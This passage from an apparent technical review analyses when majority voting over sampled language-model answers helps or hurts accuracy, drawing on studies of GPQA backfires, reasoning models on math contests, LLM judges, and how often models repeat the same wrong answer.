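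The missing information is how success rates are distributed near 50%. If no question has a success rate within ten points of 50%, Liu's bound puts accuracy at K = 401 within 0.03 points of the plateau. If success rates can lie anywhere but are no more concentrated at any point than if they were evenly spread, the bound at the same K is about six points. In the worst case, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

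### Reading a fall, a rise and a plateau

On a two-answer question with a correct mode, a larger vote is never less accurate. A benchmark of two-answer questions can therefore lose accuracy only if some of them have a wrong mode, and the size of the fall sets a minimum on how many there are. The vote on a question with a wrong mode is right less than half the time at any K, so each 1% of such questions can lower the curve by at most half a point. In the worked example, accuracy falls 11.1 points from its peak to its plateau, which implies that at least 22% of the questions have a wrong mode; the true figure is 40%. This reasoning applies to the true curve, so a measured curve has to fall by more than its sampling error before it shows that any question has a wrong mode.

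The curve can rise steadily even when some questions have wrong modes. According to Liu, a steady rise is guaranteed if, at every distance from 50%, at least as many questions have a correct mode as a wrong one. A benchmark can meet this condition with almost half of its modes wrong. The condition isn't necessary, however. The mixture of 60% easy questions at 85% and 40% difficult ones at 10% violates it, because there are no questions at 90% to offset those at 10%, but its curve still rises throughout.

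In both that mixture and the worked example, the model's most likely answer is wrong on 40% of the questions, and the two have the same easy questions.

| Samples (K) | Difficult questions at 40% | Difficult questions at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 71.1% | 58.7% |
| 7 | 70.9% | 59.4% |
| 21 | 67.0% | 60.0% |
| no limit | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The model on the right is wrong on just as many questions as the model on the left, and far more consistently. Its errors keep accuracy low from the start, so voting can lower it only a little further. Someone who looked only at the shapes of the curves would probably worry more about the left-hand one.

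The height of the plateau shows how many questions have a wrong mode. With two possible answers and no exact ties, an infinitely large vote is right on every question whose mode is correct and wrong on the rest, so the shortfall from 100% is the share of questions with a wrong mode. A question that the model answers correctly exactly half the time counts as half right, so the coin-tossing model plateaus at 50% without any wrong modes.

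If accuracy falls late in the curve, some questions must be narrowly wrong, because questions with much lower success rates have almost no accuracy left to lose by then. At a success rate of 20%, a vote over 21 samples is right only about 0.1% of the time. If a benchmark loses five points after K = 21, questions with success rates of 20% or less can account for at most a tenth of a point, and the rest must come from questions closer to 50%. A benchmark whose curve doesn't fall may still contain narrowly wrong questions, because gains on narrowly right questions can cancel the losses.

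At the other extreme, the model gets some questions wrong in every sample. These questions lower the curve by the same amount at every K, so they add to the shortfall but not to the decline as K grows. They can result from a firm false belief or from a misprint in the answer key. The decline that makes a voting curve look alarming therefore comes largely from questions on which the model is nearly undecided, and those are weak candidates for a firm belief. Better candidates are among the questions behind the shortfall already present at the first sample, but we can't tell them apart from misprints using the curve.

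### With more than two answers

Even when questions have many possible answers, a fall in accuracy still proves that the mode is wrong on some question, as long as the program breaks ties evenly. An extra sample can affect the result only by creating a tie for first place or breaking one. When a sample creates a tie, the correct answer loses if a rival has caught up with it and gains if it has caught up with a rival, and these two effects cancel exactly. When t answers are already tied, the next sample changes the correct answer's chance of winning by the sum of (p − pᵢ)/t over the tied rivals, where p is the probability of the correct answer and pᵢ that of the rival. If the correct answer is the mode, none of these terms is negative, so accuracy can't fall.

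The proof fails if the program marks ties as wrong, because three-way ties can then make accuracy drop between K = 1 and K = 3, even on a question where the model's most likely answer is correct.

A steady rise is even weaker evidence when questions have more than two possible answers. With only two, a question whose most likely answer is wrong pulls the average down as samples are added. But if the correct answer has 30%, one wrong answer has 32% and the other errors scatter, accuracy on that question can rise for the first ten samples or so and stay above its starting value for hundreds more, so a test that stops at ten samples would show only the rise.

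For a whole benchmark, the plateau is still the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct, with a tie among t answers counting as 1/t if one of them is correct. On the competition problems that Bay and Yearick analysed, majority-vote accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples, so the small Llama model's most likely answer was graded wrong on roughly 55% of them.

A late fall in accuracy is also still linked to narrowly wrong questions, but "narrowly" must refer to the gap in probability between the most common wrong answer and the correct one. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, this gap determines how fast the chance of recovering the correct answer decays as samples are added. A question with a 5% success rate can be narrowly wrong if the most common wrong answer has a probability of 6% and the rest are scattered. If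 that wrong answer has a probability of 60% instead, a vote over 21 samples has at most about a 0.05% chance of being right, so more samples can hardly lower it.

Liu's signature doesn't apply here, because a question's success rate no longer determines its curve. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?*, eight of 20 logged answers to a question are correct, and a program votes over nine of the 20, drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all the wrong answers agree and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

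The same paper measures how much this matters on SuperGPQA, a large graduate-level exam with up to ten options per question. When a log records only whether each answer was right, the model's accuracy under a vote of nine could lie anywhere in a range 16 to 33 points wide, depending on the model. Adding the number of invalid answers and the number of options narrows the range to between 8 and 14 points. Even with those additions, the logs were not enough to determine, for any of the four model configurations, whether a vote of 17 was more accurate than a vote of nine. The full answer counts showed that it was, by 0.19 to 0.56 points.

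## Measured curves: where voting levels off or gets worse

Early voting curves levelled off without falling. In 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues varied the number of samples they took from Google's Minerva. Voting reached 97% of the accuracy of a very large vote with 64 samples on MATH, a set of competition problems, and with 16 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, kept growing well past those points. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues took up to 10,000 samples per problem from Meta's Llama 3 models on the same two benchmarks. Coverage passed 95%, but majority voting stopped improving after a few hundred samples.

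Coverage grows whenever a correct answer first appears among the samples, even if it is rare, but a rare answer doesn't win a majority vote. On most questions, a few dozen samples are already enough to show which answer is most common.

### GPT-3.5 on four benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions: high-school physics from MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GPQA (science questions written by experts) and AVeriTeC (claims to fact-check). They averaged each result over 1,000 runs. On the physics questions and AVeriTeC, accuracy rose and then fell as K grew.

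In a talk on the paper, Chen and colleagues said that more votes help on 53% of the physics questions and hurt on the other 47%. If that is right, GPT-3.5's most common answer is wrong on almost half of the questions, and voting over a very large number of answers would score about 53%.

The AVeriTeC test has 500 claims, and the model must decide whether each one is refuted, supported, has conflicting evidence or lacks enough evidence. On one claim, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict in 34% of samples and one wrong verdict in 56%. If the other 10% splits evenly between the remaining two verdicts, a vote over three samples is right about 31% of the time and a vote over 100 only about 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues extended the curve to 1,000 calls, and any decline near 1,000 calls must come from claims on which the top two verdicts are closer in frequency.

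They also tried filtering, where a language model discards the answers it labels wrong before the vote. On AVeriTeC the filtered curve also rose and then fell, and on the physics questions it fell and then rose. Filtering changes the answer distribution, but a large vote still returns the most common answer that passes the filter.

Liu cites another decline. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge in a task called consultancy, where another model argues for one of two possible answers. The judge's accuracy fell slightly as the number of votes increased. The judge sees the same argument before every vote, so a persuasive case for the wrong answer could make that answer the most common vote.

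### How much noise there is to remove

The gain from voting depends heavily on how random the samples are. In the paper on estimating voting curves from two calls, Liu asked three small models two kinds of yes-or-no question: whether two questions are duplicates, and whether a sentence answers a question. Each model answered every item five times at each of three temperatures.

On the duplicates task, raising the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0 lowered its single-sample accuracy but raised the gain of a five-sample vote from −0.06 to +2.57 points. The higher temperature added noise, and voting removed some of it.

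Qwen2.5-7B had the highest single-sample accuracy on both tasks and gained at most 0.17 points from voting. At a temperature of 0.2, two of its answers to the same sentence question differed only about 0.6% of the time. Liu proves that going from one vote to three can change accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate, or 0.3 points here. A flat curve like this one means the model gives the same answer almost every time, whether it is right or wrong.

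Voting can also reverse the ranking of two models. On the sentence task, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2.0 trailed Llama at 0.2 by 0.86 points with one sample and led it by 1.04 points with five. More of Phi's errors were noise, so voting could remove more of them.

### Small models on graduate science questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted how many questions voting harms, which an average curve can't show. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times with the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna counted a question as a backfire if a vote over 64 samples had lower expected accuracy than one sample.

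| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions that backfire | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| 95% interval for that share | 49.5% to 63.6% | 59.1% to 71.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average. This is possible because, with four options, voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. If the correct answer is the most common one with just over 25% of the samples, voting adds almost 75 points. If another answer is more common, the correct one has less than 50% of the samples, so voting takes away less than 50 points. The largest gains and losses in the table are close to those limits.

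Chemistry had the highest backfire rate for both models, at 67% for Qwen and 69% for Llama. Biology had the lowest, at 37% and 42%, but it had only 19 questions.

Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions, published them with fixed thresholds, and then tested them on a test set of 151. The main prediction was that at least a third of the questions would backfire. On the test set, 60.3% did for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Bahuguna discloses that three of the original 47 questions also appear in the test set, but three questions are too few to explain such a large margin.

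The rise in Qwen's average accuracy is less well supported than the backfire rate. On the 151 test questions, its accuracy was 31.8% with either one sample or 64. The whole gain came from the 47 exploratory questions, where accuracy rose from 41.8% to about 53%. Llama's average did rise on the test questions, from 25.2% to 30.5%.

The backfire rate leaves out questions that the model never answers correctly, because voting can't lower its accuracy on them. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions and backfired on 56.6%. Questions that Qwen rarely or never answered correctly make up much of the difference.

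### What guessing would look like

We should know how a model with no relevant beliefs would score before concluding from a backfire rate above one half that the models believe many falsehoods about science.

A model with no relevant knowledge will still lean towards one option on each question, perhaps because of the option's length or a familiar word. Since this preference is unrelated to which option is correct, with four options the preferred one will be right on a quarter of the questions. If the model sometimes picks the other options too, voting will make a correct answer less likely on the remaining 75% of questions, while its average accuracy stays at 25% for any number of votes K.

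Both models' most common answer was wrong on fewer questions than this guesser's. A model that answered 8% of the questions correctly every time and guessed the rest in this way would match Llama's accuracy under a large vote, and one that did so for 16% would match Qwen's. Bahuguna treats Llama's result as weaker evidence because its single-sample accuracy is barely above chance.

This doesn't rule out false beliefs. A model that had learned a quarter of the answers and had firm misconceptions about much of the rest would produce similar totals. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible, which should make shared misconceptions more likely. But if a model systematically favored plausible falsehoods, its most common answer could be wrong on more than 75% of the questions, and neither model came close to that.

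Uniformly random guessing fits the data less well. If a model picks each of four options with equal probability, the most frequent one gets about 31% of 64 samples on average. But one answer got at least half of the samples on 119 of the 198 questions for Llama, and on 142 for Qwen. So on most questions, each model is consistently more likely to give one answer than the others.

The preference could be for an option's position rather than its scientific content. Bahuguna shuffled the options once for each question and showed them in the same order every time, so a preference for one position would also persist across all 64 samples. The correct answer was option A on 48 questions, so a model that always chose A would be wrong in every sample on the other 150, and voting wouldn't backfire on any of them.

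Coverage is also easy to misread on a multiple-choice test. Qwen gave the correct answer at least once on 188 or more of the 198 questions, but a model that picked options at random would do so on almost all of them.

### Near-ties in a pool of 64 samples

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a vote over K samples by collecting a pool of answers and drawing many subsets of size K from it. This works well when the pool is much larger than K. If K equals the size of the pool, there is only one subset, and the estimate records only which answer won.

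Suppose a model chooses between two answers to a question and picks the correct one 52% of the time. A majority vote over 64 fresh samples is right about 63% of the time, so voting helps. But if voting is measured on a single pool of 64 samples, the wrong answer has a 37% chance of winning. The vote's estimated accuracy is then zero, and voting appears to lower accuracy on the question by almost 50 points.

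Most of Bahuguna's questions have a pool of exactly 64 samples, and the rest have at most 72. On one question with 71 usable samples, drawing 64 without replacement gives an estimated vote accuracy of 99.3%, because leaving out only seven samples almost never changes the pool's winner. Drawing with replacement, which more closely imitates fresh samples, gives 70.45%.

The largest recorded losses are therefore among the least certain. Voting can lose 47 points on a question only if the correct answer has at least 47% of the samples and a wrong answer has more, up to 53%. In a pool of 64, that is a lead of about four votes. If the two answers were equally likely, one of them would lead by at least that much about 70% of the time, so voting may do no harm on the question with the largest recorded loss.

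The overall backfire rate is more reliable than the result for any one question, because some near-ties will go to the wrong answer and others to the right one. The program broke exact ties alphabetically. Bahuguna also tried breaking them at random, and the number of Qwen's backfires varied only between 109 and 113. Neither that check nor recounting with the first 64 samples of every question shows how often a new pool of samples would have a different winning answer.

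### Can the model's confidence warn of a backfire?

If a program could predict which questions voting would hurt, it could use a single sample for those and vote on the others. Bahuguna estimates that picking the best K for each question, using the answer key, would raise accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, about 14 and 17 points above a single sample. Some of that gain is an artefact, because the estimate uses the same samples to choose K and to measure accuracy. After checks that included choosing K on half the samples and scoring it on the other half, Bahuguna puts the realistic headroom at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

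Bahuguna then tried to reach it without the answer key. The first method draws eight samples and, if at least six give the same answer, returns that answer. Otherwise it votes over 64 samples. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, slightly lower than when every question got a 64-sample vote. Bahuguna also tried other settings, 22 in all, and none did meaningfully better.

Bahuguna doesn't explain why the agreement rule fails, but its design is part of the reason. When six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 samples will usually return the same answer, so the rule saves samples without changing the result. It never falls back on a single sample, which would help on questions where the most common answer is wrong.

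This doesn't explain why high agreement was such a poor sign of a correct answer. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the winning answer was right on only 52.5% of the questions. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than the 30.4% it scored when fewer than half of its samples agreed. That difference is well within sampling error, since the two figures are based on 35 and 79 questions respectively. Both of Llama's figures are close to the 25% that a guesser with stable preferences would score at every level of agreement.

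The second method used entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one next token and rises as it spreads the probability more evenly. The program averaged entropy over four complete responses. If the average was low, it returned their most common answer, and otherwise it voted over 64 responses. For both models, this method scored within a tenth of a point of always voting over 64.

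Here Bahuguna found a clear reason. The rule was measuring how predictable the prose was, because the average response is 602 tokens long and only one of them is the answer. In a subset of Qwen's responses, the average entropy was 0.2232 over all tokens and 0.2237 without the answer token, which averaged 0.0536.

The third signal was the probability of the answer itself. Bahuguna sampled Qwen again, 64 times per question, and calculated the answer-token margin, which is the log-probability of the option letter the model chose minus that of the next most likely letter. A margin of 10 corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to one.

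Samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question had a median margin of at least 20.4, which is odds of more than 700 million to one. At least 75.5% of them had a margin above 10. Both figures exceeded the thresholds Bahuguna had registered, 15 and 60%, in a single test on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

So two samples can give different answers to the same question, each with near-certainty when the model writes the answer. Bahuguna infers that the answer is effectively fixed by the time the model writes the letter, and that the randomness is in which chain of reasoning it writes. High confidence at the answer token is therefore poor evidence of a lasting belief. That confidence belongs to a single run and the reasoning written in it, a possibility Smolin and Wilder raised.

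The margin carries some information when samples from all the questions are pooled, exceeding 10 for 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones. But a vote chooses between answers to the same question. When Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples within each question, the difference was −1.4 points (95% interval −5.0 to +2.1). The pooled difference could arise because the model is both more confident and more accurate on easier questions.

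The margin results come only from the Qwen model. Bahuguna registered a replication on a second model but didn't score it, because 29% of the responses ran out of tokens and the rest would have been a sample biased toward short answers. Bahuguna also didn't build a voting rule from the margin, so a better use of it might still work.

### Reasoning models on competition mathematics

The Qwen and Llama models in these tests are small and aren't reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Bahuguna tried to test three reasoning models but couldn't afford to do it properly. The provider didn't offer one of them on pay-per-use terms, another answered only 64.6% of the time within 16,384 tokens, and the third never answered within 4,096.

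Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, collected 4,096 complete responses per problem from each of five open-weight reasoning models. They drew votes of up to 512 responses from that pool and repeated each measurement 64 times. Because the pool is eight times as large as the largest vote, their estimates avoid most of the trouble with near-ties. The problems come mainly from mathematics contests, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT, each of which has 30 problems.

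| Model and contest | One sample | Best vote, K up to 512 | Vote over 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 83.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.6% | 87.8% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.4% | 63.3% |

Most of these curves level off. Voting adds between 4 and 12 points over a single sample, and in five of the six rows the vote over 512 samples is within half a point of the best result at any K. The small declines are partly due to selection, because the "best" column takes the highest of several noisy measurements and would tend to exceed the result at 512 even if the true curve were flat.

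The largest decline, 2.5 points for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, is smaller than the 3.3 points one problem is worth, so a wrong answer slowly overtaking the correct one on a single problem would be enough to produce it. The final score of 85.3% is consistent with this explanation. It falls between 25 and 26 correct answers out of 30, so on at least one problem the winner still varied from one vote of 512 answers to the next. DeepSeek-8B's 86.7% on the same contest corresponds to exactly 26 out of 30, as one would expect once the vote has settled on every problem.

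Judging by these plateaus, DeepSeek-8B's most common answer is wrong on about four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and Qwen3-32B's is wrong on about 11 of the 30 HMMT problems.

Fu and colleagues also measured confidence over whole responses. In one version, they kept the 10% of responses with the highest average confidence and took a weighted vote among them. This raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT from 69.6% to 84.3%, or by more than four problems. Confidence must therefore carry some information about which responses to the same problem are correct, unlike the margin at Qwen2.5's answer token. But the same filter lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the same contest from 92.9% to 80.3%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems on which the model is most confident in a wrong answer.

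### A judge that gets worse with more votes

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer decline in a reasoning model on a different kind of task. Models judged whether another AI system's work met a specific requirement, called a rubric. For example, a rubric might require a coding agent to read a file before editing it. The judge answers yes or no, and people have labelled the correct answers.

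Six models judged a fifth of the benchmark nine times each, at a temperature of 1. On research reports, voting changed their scores by between −0.2 and +1.2 points. On coding agents' records, which average 49,000 tokens, all the models except GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort improved by up to 4.5 points and then mostly levelled off.

| Change from a single vote, in points | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
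|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |

Voting can lower GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on one task and still help on another. In the contest experiments, a majority vote over 512 answers raised the model's HMMT score by 14 points, from 78.9% to 92.9%.

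The scoring partly explains the size of GPT-OSS-120B's decline. Peng and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to rubrics that the work meets and those it fails, averaged over four categories. Only 17% of the coding rubrics in the full benchmark are failures, so an error on one of those lowers the score about five times as much as an error on one of the others. Between seven and nine votes, the model's balanced score fell by 2.3 points, but its plain accuracy fell by only about 0.15 points, judging by their breakdown. A few heavily weighted rubrics could account for most of the drop in the balanced score.

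The breakdown is flawed because it groups rubrics by the outcome of the nine-run vote. Peng and colleagues separated the rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B judged correctly in more than half of its nine runs from those it judged correctly in fewer than half. The second group makes up 19.8% of the total. Its accuracy was 10.5% with one vote, 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and 0.0% with nine. The nine-vote figure had to be zero, because the group contains only rubrics that most of the nine runs got wrong.

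The final zero is true by definition, because a majority vote over nine verdicts must be wrong when at most four of them are correct. Some of the earlier decline also follows from the definition, because the smaller votes draw on the same runs. A rubric that the model judges correctly 55% of the time has a 38% chance of falling into this group, and would then count as one on which voting hurts.

Sorting this way would produce two opposite curves even for a judge that answered by tossing a coin. After nine tosses per rubric, about half the rubrics would go into the upper group, with an average accuracy of 64%, and the rest into the lower group, with 36%. Voting over the same tosses would then appear to raise the upper group to 100% and reduce the lower group to zero. An analyst can avoid this by sorting the rubrics on some runs and measuring the vote on others.

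But GPT-OSS-120B judged the rubrics in its lower group correctly in an average of 10.5% of single runs, far below the coin-tosser's 36%. Near-ties that happened to fall the wrong way can't explain a rate that low, so the model must get most of these rubrics wrong almost every time.

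## How often wrong answers repeat under the same prompt

GPT-OSS-120B could give only two verdicts on each rubric, so its wrong verdicts on a rubric always matched. When a question has many possible answers, the wrong ones can differ or repeat. To find out which is more common, researchers have asked models the same questions many times and compared the wrong answers.

### Errors that every sample repeats

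In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a strict test for repeated errors. When a model's greedy answer to a question is wrong, they draw 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They call the error self-consistent if all 15 samples mean the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. A separate model compares the answers in pairs and treats two as equivalent if each implies the other.

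Nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, answered science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA). The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

The number of self-consistent errors, where all 15 samples give the same wrong answer, also depends on sampling noise, so it can rise even if a larger model has lost some of a smaller one's misconceptions. If a wrong answer has a probability of 90%, all 15 samples will give it about 21% of the time. At 98%, they will do so about 74% of the time. Suppose a small model's most likely answer is wrong on 100 questions, with a probability of 90% on each. A larger model answers half of those questions correctly but gives the same wrong answer 98%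 of the time on the rest. The number of self-consistent errors would rise from about 21 to 37, even though the larger model's most likely answer is wrong on half as many questions.

Tan and colleagues then tested four ways of detecting errors. They scored each by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges below cover four models and both sets of questions.

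| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread. It fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition, because when every sample repeats the same wrong answer, the samples spread no more than they would if all of them were correct.

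The probe, which reads the model's internal activity, is more informative because it performs well above chance even on errors that look perfectly confident judging by the model's outputs. A probe trained on one set of questions and tested on the other did worse, at 0.69 to 0.79, so some of what it learned was specific to the subject.

Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure understates how often the same wrong answer is both models' most frequent one, because it counts only questions where Llama repeated the error in every sample. Still, misprints in the answer key probably explain few of Qwen's repeated errors, because a question with a wrong key would count towards the overlap if both models consistently gave the true answer.

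Tan and colleagues used this difference between models to improve detection. They gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's internal activity, and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. They did not establish what causes the errors, but suggest they may come from common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

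### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in size, training data and much else, so comparing the two groups can't show what reasoning does to errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoids this problem by using Qwen3, a model family in which a setting turns the long chain of thought on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi compared the two modes in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, drawing eight samples per question at a temperature of 0.6.

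The main measure is the collision index, which is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

collision index = sum of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), over all the wrong answers a

Suppose eight samples on the hill ride consist of two correct answers of 15 and six wrong ones: 20 four times, 40 once and 10 once. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of wrong answers, and 4 × 3 = 12 of them match, so the index is 0.4. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers were 20, and 0 if all six were different.

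The index is calculated from the wrong answers alone and measures how concentrated they are. If six of eight samples are right and the other two both give 20, the index is 1, even though the correct answer wins the vote easily.

Althoubi averaged the index over all questions with at least two wrong samples. The benchmarks were three sets of mathematics problems with open-ended answers (MATH-500, AIME and AMC), GPQA Diamond with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro with up to ten. The last two columns show the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct.

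| Benchmark and model size | Collision index, off | Collision index, on | Mostly wrong, off | Mostly wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
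| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.133. If reasoning made no difference, it would rise in all ten about once in a thousand times. That probability holds only if the comparisons are independent, and they aren't, because they involve only two models that answered the same questions. Althoubi therefore gives more weight to the finding that each model showed a rise on all five benchmarks.

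If the wrong answers to a GPQA question fall on only two options, an index of 0.65 corresponds to a split of about 77% to 23%, and an index of 0.77 to about 87% to 13%. The format of the question affects how often wrong answers repeat more than the reasoning setting does. Even with reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same AIME problem matched only 19% to 26% of the time.

### Whether reasoning itself concentrates the errors

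Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so it gets a different set of questions wrong in each mode. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 117 questions with reasoning off and on 25 with it on. Those 25 may be unusual questions that tend to produce one particular mistake in either mode.

Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions with at least two wrong samples in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.124. This consistency is the main evidence for a rise, because only three of the nine 95% intervals exclude zero, all on the multiple-choice tests.

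The paper also reports that reasoning cut the number of distinct answers on the open-ended problems to between 43% and 65% of the original number. This is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems, because on AIME the 8B model gave about a third as many wrong answers with reasoning on, so it had far fewer chances to produce different ones.

Althoubi argues that a preference for an option's position can't explain the rise on multiple-choice tests, because the weights and the prompt are the same in both modes. But the model could rely on position more or less when it reasons at length, and the study didn't test shuffled options. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, if reasoning makes the samples agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

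A wider comparison included reasoning models from the Olmo 3 family and non-reasoning models from the Gemma 3 family. On MATH-500, all four reasoning models had a collision index above 0.45 and all four non-reasoning models were below it, as Althoubi had predicted. On GPQA, the two groups overlapped. Gemma 3-27B had an index of 0.722, higher than either Olmo model, so something other than reasoning can also concentrate a model's errors.

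### Fewer questions for the vote to lose

If reasoning models' wrong answers coincide more often, voting should help those models less. Results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 seem at first to fit this. Going from one sample to a vote over eight raised accuracy by 5.0 points with reasoning off (from 84.4% to 89.4%), but by only 1.6 points with reasoning on (from 94.8% to 96.4%).

Most of that difference arises because the model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, so voting has fewer to correct. Voting removed 32% of the errors with reasoning off and 31% with it on. For the 32B model, it removed 30% and 29%.

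Concentrated errors do little harm overall because reasoning also reduces the number of questions on which they could decide the vote. Averaged over the ten comparisons, more than half of the model's samples were wrong on 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and on 13.6% with it on. On the remaining questions, at least half of the samples are correct, so the correct answer almost always wins the vote however the errors are distributed.

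Concentration could still hurt on questions that the model gets mostly wrong but sometimes right. On these questions, majority voting with the 8B model gave the correct answer 13.0% of the time with reasoning off and 6.7% with it on. With the 32B model, the rate fell from 20.1% to 14.9%. Both rates fell as expected, but there were few such questions, and Althoubi doesn't treat the result as confirmation.

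The paper also uses concentration to explain why agreement failed to predict backfires in Bahuguna's experiments, but those experiments didn't use reasoning models, so a change caused by switching on a reasoning mode can't explain their results. Agreement also remained useful in Althoubi's own data. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, its AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was 0.952 with reasoning off and 0.918 with it on.

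### Weighting votes by confidence

A vote could overcome a repeated error if it gave more weight to samples that are more likely to be correct. Althoubi tried seven sets of weights. Six each used one signal, such as the length of the response, the log-probability of the answer or the score from a probe. The seventh combined all six signals using a formula fitted on MATH-500.

Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 comparisons with plain majority voting showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

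Confidence-weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 64,566 of 65,576 cases, or 98.5%. If eight samples split five to three, the three need an average weight more than 1.67 times that of the five to win, and the signals seldom differed that much in the minority's favor. Where the two votes disagreed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time, so confidence weighting may help slightly, but it changes the result too rarely to matter much.

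This result doesn't contradict the large gain that Fu and colleagues obtained for DeepSeek-8B by discarding the least confident 90% of responses before voting. Althoubi had only eight samples per question and kept all of them. Discarding samples can change the answer distribution much more than moderate weights can.

In the fitted formula for Qwen3-8B, the weight on confidence, measured by the answer's log-probability, was positive with reasoning off (+0.129) and negative with it on (−0.176). The formula also includes agreement and four other signals, so the negative weight describes only what confidence adds once those are known. Confidence could still predict correct answers when used alone. Althoubi therefore goes too far in concluding that a confident answer token predicts an error when the model reasons. He suggests that the token may reflect how firmly the chain has settled on an answer.

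### A simulated voter with fixed preferences

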